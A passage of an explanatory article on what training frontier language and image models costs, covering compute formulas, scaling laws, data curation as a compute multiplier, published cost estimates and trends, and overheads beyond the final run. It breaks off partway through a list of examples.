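# The cost of training leading image and language models, and how data curation lowers it

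## What a training run consumes and where data enters the bill

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. The developer repeats this many thousands of times on specialised chips. Training the largest language models costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

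The cost of the most expensive training run grows by a factor of about 3.5 each year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Matching last year's best model, however, costs less than it did last year. Leading developers adopt the cheaper methods but still spend more in total, to build more capable models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes the falling cost of a given capability to better algorithms or better data.

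### From tokens to dollars

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model is trained to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, though reasoning training and producing synthetic data can now add substantially to the total. Most research on data curation concerns pretraining, as do the calculations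 here.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A simple approximation gives the total for a pretraining run:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six has a plain origin. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much again.

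The approximation is rough but usable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists Gopher with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Six times their product is 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth below the paper's figure of 5.76 × 10²³. D is the number of tokens the network processes, including repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 700 million parameters trained with five passes over 250 million tokens, so D was 1.25 billion and the run took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

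Dividing C by the useful speed of a chip gives chip-hours, which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, multiply by an hourly rental price to get a cost. The example below applies this to a small language model, using assumed round numbers for chip speed, utilisation and rental price. The chip speed is close to the rated 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a real run achieves.

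| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | chosen | 1 billion |
| Tokens, D | 20 per parameter | 20 billion |
| Compute, C | 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Useful chip speed | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Chip time | (1.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) | 300,000 seconds, or 83.3 chip-hours |
| Cost | 83.3 × $3 | $250 |

At the same rates, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 4,900 times the compute and costs about $1.2 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $210 million, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that. These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, and assume that the developer rents its chips. A developer that owns its chips instead bears an amortised cost, which is the value the hardware loses during the run.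 Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give figures about twice as high on average.

The cost of processing a token does not depend on its content, so a token of spam costs as much as a token from a good textbook. Curation can lower the cost of training by reducing the number of tokens, or the size of the model, needed to reach a given level of performance.

### What the compute buys

The standard measure of pretraining performance is the loss, which is computed on text held back from training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, its exponential, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

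Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The fitted formula that describes this is a scaling law, and the version from Hoffmann and colleagues is the usual starting point:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The loss is a floor, E, plus a penalty for too few parameters and a penalty for too little data. E reflects the unpredictability of language, since the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly each one shrinks.

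To estimate the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the published values were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents had added to the error. The old constants imply an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit, with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for its own model. The faulty values still appear in later work, for example in the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

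With the corrected constants, the $250 model has a parameter penalty of 0.357 and a data penalty of 0.356. Adding these to the floor gives a loss of 2.53, or a perplexity of about 12.6. Doubling the tokens to 40 billion doubles the cost to $500 and lowers the loss by only 0.08.

Such small differences in loss matter. Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher, which had been trained on too little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models far beyond that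 ratio because they are cheaper to run afterwards.

Constants fitted in one setting should be applied to another with care. Lovelace and colleagues took constants fitted to Hoffmann's runs on a web corpus called C4 and applied them to another team's single-pass runs on the same corpus. The borrowed constants explained 71% of the variation in loss, and refitting them raised that to 99%. Extrapolating to larger runs is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the law to small runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute, and the forecasts got worse as the difference in compute grew. The losses worked out above illustrate how the formula behaves and should not be used for budgeting.

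### Where better data can act

The simplest possibility is that better data lowers B. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) write the data penalty as B/(DᵇQᵍ), where Q runs from just above 0 for badly corrupted text to 1 for clean text, and g measures how much quality matters. Lowering Q therefore has the same effect as raising B. They tested the formula by adding noise to training text at seven levels of quality and three dataset sizes, and loss changed predictably with Q. They also cite earlier work on machine translation in which moderate noise shifted the curve without changing the exponent. However, injected noise is simpler than the faults of real web text, much of which is fluent but useless.

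Cutting B by a small percentage saves a larger percentage of tokens, because the number of tokens needed for a given data penalty is proportional to B raised to the power 1/b, and 1/b is about 2.7 here. Cutting B by 10% saves about a quarter of the tokens. Cutting it by 22% saves about half, which would reduce the cost of the $250 model to $125.

Raising the exponent b would be more valuable still, because the saving would grow with the run. If curation raised b by 5%, every hundredfold increase in data would enlarge the saving in tokens by a further 26%. It is hard to establish whether curation raises b in practice. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus, and to FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered educational subset. From FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu, b rose from 0.427 to 0.459 and B rose from 4,964 to 8,776. Despite the higher B, the overall data penalty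 was smaller on FineWeb-Edu, by 9% at one billion tokens and by 14% at six billion.

The apparent improvement in the exponent may not be real, for two reasons. The team measured each loss on held-out text from the same corpus as the training data, and educational prose may be easier to predict; the floor E also fell, from 1.84 to 1.69. B and b are also hard to estimate separately, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

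Better data can also help without changing either constant, by resembling the task more closely. People do not use language models to predict random web pages, and even a clean, varied corpus can differ greatly from what a test measures. This mismatch is the train–target gap. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives a clear example. Models trained on The Pile, a curated mixture of 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did worse on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English than models trained on an older and much smaller set of web pages. The order might well have reversed on a test of legal drafting. The experiment compared models by test score rather than loss because the corpora differed.

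### The compute multiplier

All of these effects can be expressed as a compute multiplier. Suppose a developer trains models of increasing size on an ordinary corpus and plots test accuracy against compute, then does the same with a curated corpus. The horizontal distance between the two curves gives the compute multiplier, which is the compute needed to reach a given accuracy with the ordinary corpus divided by the compute needed to reach it with the curated corpus. The figures below are invented, and the dollar amounts use the prices assumed earlier.

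| Accuracy reached | Ordinary corpus | Curated corpus | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP ($250) | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ($83) | 3 |
| 60% | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP ($25,000) | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP ($12,500) | 2 |

The same corpus has a multiplier of 3 or 2 depending on where on the curves one measures it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the same ratio for algorithms compute-equivalent gain, and calls an improvement scale-independent if the ratio stays constant as runs grow. Under the scaling law, data that changes only B has this property. At every budget, the developer reaches the same loss with the same number of parameters and a fixed fraction of the tokens, so lowering B by a tenth always gives a multiplier of about 1.33. The optimal number of tokens per parameter also falls. This agrees with Bi and colleagues' finding, reported by Besiroglu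 and colleagues, that the optimal number is lower for higher-quality data.

A multiplier also depends on the test used to measure it. A corpus with a multiplier of 3 on general-knowledge questions may give no benefit on programming, and a multiplier means little unless it is reported with its test and range of compute.

### The four operations of curation

Data curation covers every choice a developer makes about training data before or during training. It starts from a data pool, the raw collection, which is mostly web text for language models and mostly images with the captions found beside them for image–text models. Filtering removes items that a rule or a trained classifier scores as poor, such as spam, garbled text or captions unrelated to their images. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so that the run does not use compute on material the network has already processed. Selection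 and mixing set how much of each kind of material goes in, such as the share of code or of pictures similar to those in the intended use. Rewriting uses a model to rephrase, expand or recaption the source material. The resulting synthetic data can enlarge the pool, while the other operations only cut or reweight it.

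## How fast the largest training runs are getting more expensive

A compute multiplier of 2 halves the price of reaching a given level of performance, so it saves the most money on the largest runs. Developers seldom publish what those runs cost, so almost every price given for a leading model is an outside estimate, as are the growth rates fitted to those prices. The most detailed estimates come from a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues.

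### Pricing a run from its chip-hours

The team began with Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these it selected the 41 frontier models, meaning those that ranked among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. Because only rank at release counts, a run costing a few thousand dollars could qualify in 2017, while one costing a million could be excluded in 2023.

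The team needed the number of chip-hours used to train each model. Some developers report how many chips they used and for how long. For the other models, the team could divide the training compute by the speed the chips achieved, as in the $250 example above. It then needed a price per chip-hour, which differs between owned and rented chips.

Chips that a developer owns lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the historical rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip's value falls by a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, each year, and it keeps about 72% of its value after twelve months. The team ignored breakdowns, since manufacturers replace faulty chips under warranty. The value of a chip when training starts is then

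V = P × 10^(−0.14t)

where P is the purchase price, including the chip's share of the server and the network, and t is the number of years since the chip became available. The amortised cost of the run is the part of that value that the run uses up:

amortised cost ≈ V × (H ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

H is the number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last number, 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, is the yearly rate at which value falls at the start of the run. The formula treats the decline as linear, so for a run lasting a full year it would give a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%. The median run in the data, however, lasted only about 33 days.

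The research collaboration BigScience published the number of chip-hours it used to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on Nvidia A100 chips, which makes the cost easier to estimate. The calculation below takes most of its inputs from the study, but assumes that training began 1.5 years after the chips became available, that each chip and its share of the server draw up to 0.8 kilowatts, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

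| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one chip | earliest recorded price | $15,000 |
| Adding the server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value when training starts | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.5) | $18,900 |
| Chip-years used | 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 | 132.6 |
| Amortised hardware cost | $18,900 × 132.6 × 0.322 | $807,000 |
| Energy | 1,161,261 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25 × $0.08 | $70,000 |
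| Total | | $877,000 |

The factor of 1.66 comes from comparing the price of an eight-chip server with that of eight separate chips, and the factor of 1.23 adds the cost of the cables and switches between servers. In the energy line, 0.75 is the average fraction of its rated power that a chip draws, and 1.25 covers cooling and losses in the data centre. The result agrees with the study, which gives $800,000 in one passage and $900,000 in another.

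The cloud method, which was also used to price the $250 model, replaces all of this with a rental price that already includes energy and networking. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with a price for the right chip, date and likely provider. They preferred the rate for a three-year contract because the quotes they requested from providers were well below list prices. For BLOOM, this method gives $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour, compared with about 76 cents in the table above.

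Very few developers have published enough to test either method. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the whole project's energy, and the same share of its €3 million grant is about $1.2 million. That lies between the two estimates, nearer the amortised one. For Meta's OPT-175B, both estimates were too low. Its training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while the cloud method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $700,000. The team still recommends the amortised method for frontier models, because their developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. But that method gave less than the developer's own figure in both tests, and both runs were tiny by current standards.

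### Growth from 2016 to 2023

The team found the growth rate for each of several measures of cost by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date.

| Measure of cost | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| The same, without Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |
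| Buying the hardware | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 |

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the analysis for a general audience. That version covered 45 models and found the same central growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Differences within the interval of 2.0 to 2.9 compound quickly. Over eight years, cost grows by a factor of 256 at 2.0 times a year, about 1,100 at 2.4, and about 5,000 at 2.9.

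Including Google's chips makes the estimated growth rate much lower. Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, and does not sell them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated what each generation costs to manufacture and what a comparable Nvidia chip would sell for, then took the geometric mean of the two. The result was about $5,000 per chip for every generation from 2015 to 2021, although the chips became more than five times faster over that period, so Google's computing gets cheaper quickly in these estimates. The rate without Google's chips, 3 times a year, may be the better guide for a developer that has to buy its chips, though it rests on only 22 models.

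The team's other assumptions affect the cost estimates more than the growth rate. Assuming slower depreciation, at 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and an extreme rate of 0.3 raises them by 30%. Neither changes the growth rate significantly. With faster depreciation, a run uses up more of the hardware's value, but the hardware is worth less when the run begins, so the two effects partly cancel. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 also gives similar growth.

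Estimates for individual models are much less reliable. The team's 90% interval for a model trained on ordinary chips runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, mainly because the number of chip-hours is uncertain. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the central estimate is $40 million, so the interval is $12 million to $160 million.

That $40 million covers the electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. Buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million. At the assumed rate of depreciation, a cluster loses less than 3% of its value in a month, so a run of a few months uses up only a small part of that value, and the developer can then train other models on the same machines. The amortised cost is the right figure to compare with the income from the model, while the purchase price indicates how much capital a company needs to train such a model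 on its own machines.

### The trend in 2026

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate for training costs of 3.5 times a year, faster than the older rate of 2.4. Over three years, the newer rate multiplies costs by 43 and the older one by 14. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023.

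These numbers are roughly consistent. If compute grows fivefold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it, spending has to grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times. Using the older rate of 1.38, which the 2024 study used for depreciation, gives 3.6. The agreement is only approximate because the growth rates for compute and performance per dollar cover different periods. Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly since 2023. According to Epoch AI, it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

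Different samples probably explain much of the gap between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year. The older study covers the ten largest models of any kind since late 2015, including image classifiers and game-playing systems. The compute trend on the dashboard covers only the five largest language models, since 2020. Both rates appear on Epoch AI's website, which still gives 2.4 times a year on the page listing each model's cost.

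That list, in 2023 dollars, includes these runs:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
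| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
| Parti (images) | Google | June 2022 | 5.1 × 10²³ | $400,000 |
| DALL-E (images) | OpenAI | January 2021 | 4.7 × 10²² | $100,000 |

Grok 4 cost 12.5 times as much as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, a growth rate of about 3 times a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4 to July 2025 gives about $300 million at the older growth rate and about $730 million at the newer one, and Grok 4's cost falls between them. But Grok 4 is a single data point, and no other model on the list cost more than a tenth as much. The list also has no models released after July 2025, and it leaves out some that were probably very expensive, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

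The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, also published training cost estimates in its 2024 edition, based on cloud prices. The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers compute, power and emissions instead. Its emissions estimates give a rough idea of which runs are missing from Epoch AI's list. Grok 4's estimated emissions are 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, 14 times the figure for GPT-4 and close to the ratio of their costs. Grok 3, which has no price on the list, is estimated at 59,200 tons, so it was evidently similar in scale to Grok 4. Emissions cannot be converted directly into dollars, because they also depend on how a data centre gets its electricity.

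Image generators rank low on these lists. Parti cost about an eighth as much as PaLM, a Google language model that appeared less than three months earlier, and DALL-E cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI's list includes no dedicated image generator after Parti, though it does include Amazon's Titan, a family of models that handles both text and images, at $8 million. Image generators may still have become more expensive, because they fall off any ranking by compute once enough language models use more. The growth rates above therefore describe language models and general-purpose models that can also read images, and should not be applied to image generation without separate evidence.

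### A billion dollars by 2027

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4's $40 million and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to reach that level much sooner. He said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

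Measured by amortised cost, Amodei's date was too early, since the highest published estimate more than a year later was $500 million. The study's projection has held up better. For the record cost to reach $1 billion at the start of 2027, it would have to double in the 18 months after Grok 4, a growth rate of only 1.6 times a year. No run on Epoch AI's list has reached $1 billion, but the list ends in mid-2025 and any single estimate could be off by more than a factor of two.

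The answer also depends on how cost is measured. Renting enough chips for Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost slightly over $1 billion at $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the rates assumed for the $250 model. By that measure, training runs crossed the billion-dollar threshold in July 2025. But the projection was about amortised cost, so it should be judged on that.

Larger runs may start soon. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model to January 2027. Vladimir Nesov, an online commentator who estimates the size of unreleased models, guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (reply in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). That would cost $1.5 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, or closer to $800 million if chips have kept improving at the recent rate. The run would start just as the projection ends, and Nesov's guess could easily be wrong by a factor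 of two or three.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers have published little that could confirm or correct these estimates. According to Stanford HAI, several of the most resource-intensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Anthropic disclosed more on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

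Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the statement about 10²⁶ FLOP holds for some of the models that advanced the frontier and that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the disclosure. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, backslashN points out. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the final run for a model below 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost under $100 million, at most a fifth of the Grok 4 estimate.

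Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic had contacted Mollick with this information and added that future models would be much bigger.

"Most" allows exceptions. Nesov argues that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest 2026 models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10²⁶, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. The disclosure therefore sets no upper limit on the cost of Anthropic's most expensive run, but it does rule out the assumption that every leading Claude model needed a record-breaking run.

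Before the disclosure, Nesov estimated that pretraining the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that Anthropic used 8-bit numbers, which many chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Nesov now considers a quarter of that compute, performed with 16-bit numbers. The hardware estimate has fallen only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000, because each operation takes longer at the higher precision. An error in FLOP does not cause a proportional error in cost, so a cost trend can be less wrong than the corresponding compute trend.

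One common way of estimating undisclosed compute can produce overestimates. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI bases its estimates on hardware, or on model size and data, where it can. Otherwise, it may infer a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This works if every developer gets the same performance from each FLOP. But a model trained with better algorithms or better data, for example through good curation, will score higher than its compute would suggest, so the compute estimate will be too high and the training run can look more expensive than it was.

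Anthropic's disclosure does not justify scaling down every other company's estimates to match. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also proposed that regulation of large developers should apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and the disclosure helps its case by giving evidence that strong models fall below the higher threshold. But the company expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than most competitors', so it had no obvious reason to understate its compute.

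### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A company's newest model does not always take the most compute to train. Until GPT-5, each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That comparison covers only the final training runs, and total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

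The explanation is a change in post-training, the training that follows pretraining and consists largely of reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to benefit from far more post-training compute, which led to reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

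The dollar amounts are imprecise. A note in the same article says GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, which is hard to reconcile with the $200 million figure. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

This account explains why OpenAI could manage with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI lacked time. Post-training at that scale would have needed many experiments on a large, slow model, along with high-quality training tasks that take months to design. Meanwhile, competitors were ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though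 Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

Post-training accounts for differences between models that neither the loss nor the size of the pretraining run would predict. 机器之心 reports that on OpenAI's published curve, GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3, a reasoning model, at 0.876 against 0.902. Yet GPT-4.5 gets 137 and o3 gets 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher on the index.

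Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of the pretraining budget, post-training would match that budget after eight months, and any increase after that would raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and the evaluation group METR found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, according to 机器之心. Larger runs could explain this, but so could better algorithms or data, so it is still unclear whether the forecast was right.

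### What this does to the trend

If outside estimates had always been three times too high, the growth rate fitted to them would still be right, but the errors may have grown as developers disclosed less. Suppose the estimates for 2020, when developers still published parameter and token counts, are accurate and those for 2026 are three times too high. Compute would then have grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year instead of 5. If the same error carried over fully into dollars, cost would have grown by a factor of 2.9 a year instead of 3.5, though Nesov's revision suggests that it might not carry over fully.

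Ranking models by estimated compute makes this worse. A model is more likely to make the top five if its compute has been overestimated, so the estimates for the selected models tend to be too high, and this bias grows the less developers disclose. Anthropic's statement affects some series more than others. It requires no corrections to Epoch AI's list of costs, which contains no Claude models, but after August 2024 that list depends entirely on Grok 4.

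Training compute has grown more slowly for the best models than for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so compute for these models grew by a factor of at most 1.6 a year. Compute for the largest runs grew by a factor of 5 a year over the same period, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors. Anthropic's disclosure extends the pattern into 2026. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP uses less than five times GPT-4's compute, which is also growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year if the model came out in mid-2026.

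Chip performance per dollar has improved at nearly the same rate. For leading models that stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, the price of the final training run may therefore have risen only slightly since 2023, while the record price rose more than tenfold. According to 机器之心, Kaplan suggests that algorithms are improving so fast that a developer could remain at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 3.5 times a year therefore describes the most expensive runs reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what the next leading model will cost to train or to a developer's total budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

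## What the price of a single run leaves out

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in that quarter, and only a small part of it can have gone into the final training run of any one Claude model. Yet people usually compare models by the price of their final runs. One of the best-known prices is $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, an open language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

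### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chip is Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
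| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The published hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters process each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens. To finish in the stated time, each chip had to achieve about 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies formulas to the model and predicts 2.5 million hours, close to the published number. But it puts the cost of those hours at $2.9 million, or $1.16 each, so the dollar figure is less certain than the hours.

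DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In an ablation experiment, researchers train models that differ in one respect to find out how much that difference matters. Some of this work went into DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model on which the company tested the two main features of the architecture. DeepSeek also had to confirm that training with 8-bit numbers works at this scale.

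The $10,000 for post-training leaves out even more. DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly from the output of a model in the company's R1 series, and the table omits the cost of developing that model. The main run never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, so the total includes no failed attempts. DeepSeek also used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would cost about $63 million to buy even at the $30,600 per chip calculated earlier for the older A100.

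Papers disagree about what DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million figure shows. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was far more cost-efficient. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) also calls DeepSeek-V3 exceptionally efficient, citing its lower chip-hours, cost and energy use compared with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses DeepSeek's figure as its example of reducing training to a single dollar amount. The Olmo team reports elapsed time instead, which it considers more representative of the resources it needed.

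DeepSeek did save money on the final run. Llama 3.1-405B, which came out only five months before DeepSeek-V3, is a better comparison than GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 on older chips. At DeepSeek's hourly price and chip speed, Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $62 million, more than ten times the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. But the lower figure does not show that a newcomer with $5.6 million could have produced DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek never claimed that it did.

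Olmo 3's post-training illustrates how much work can surround a run. To choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters, the team trained four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of post-training. Evaluating and merging the results took about another 12 hours. At a later stage, a full set of trials needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

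Published prices may also cover different stages of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1 and $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax. The MiniMax-M1 price covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. It leaves out the existing model that MiniMax started from and the further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning.

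### Experiments, idle chips and mistakes

Databricks, a data software company, released an open language model called DBRX in 2024. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, put the total cost at about $20 million, according to the Taiwanese news item *Databricks執行長揭AI訓練驚人成本 斥2千萬美元開發DBRX模型* (商傳媒, 2026). Training the model directly cost $4 million, and Ghodsi attributed the other $16 million to exploration, downtime and mistakes caused by inexperience. He explained that a cluster does not run continuously, and that a team works up from small runs to the full one to avoid spending most of its money before discovering that the result is disappointing.

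The news item is compiled from foreign press reports and does not break down the $16 million by cause. The breakdown matters to anyone applying the ratio elsewhere, because a more experienced team would make fewer mistakes but would still have to explore.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the same ratio for compute alone. They concluded that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence came from a few developers:

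- The smaller versions of GPT-3 used 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 14% of what the largest one used. The true ratio for GPT-3 must be higher than 1.14, because this leaves out failures and other experiments.
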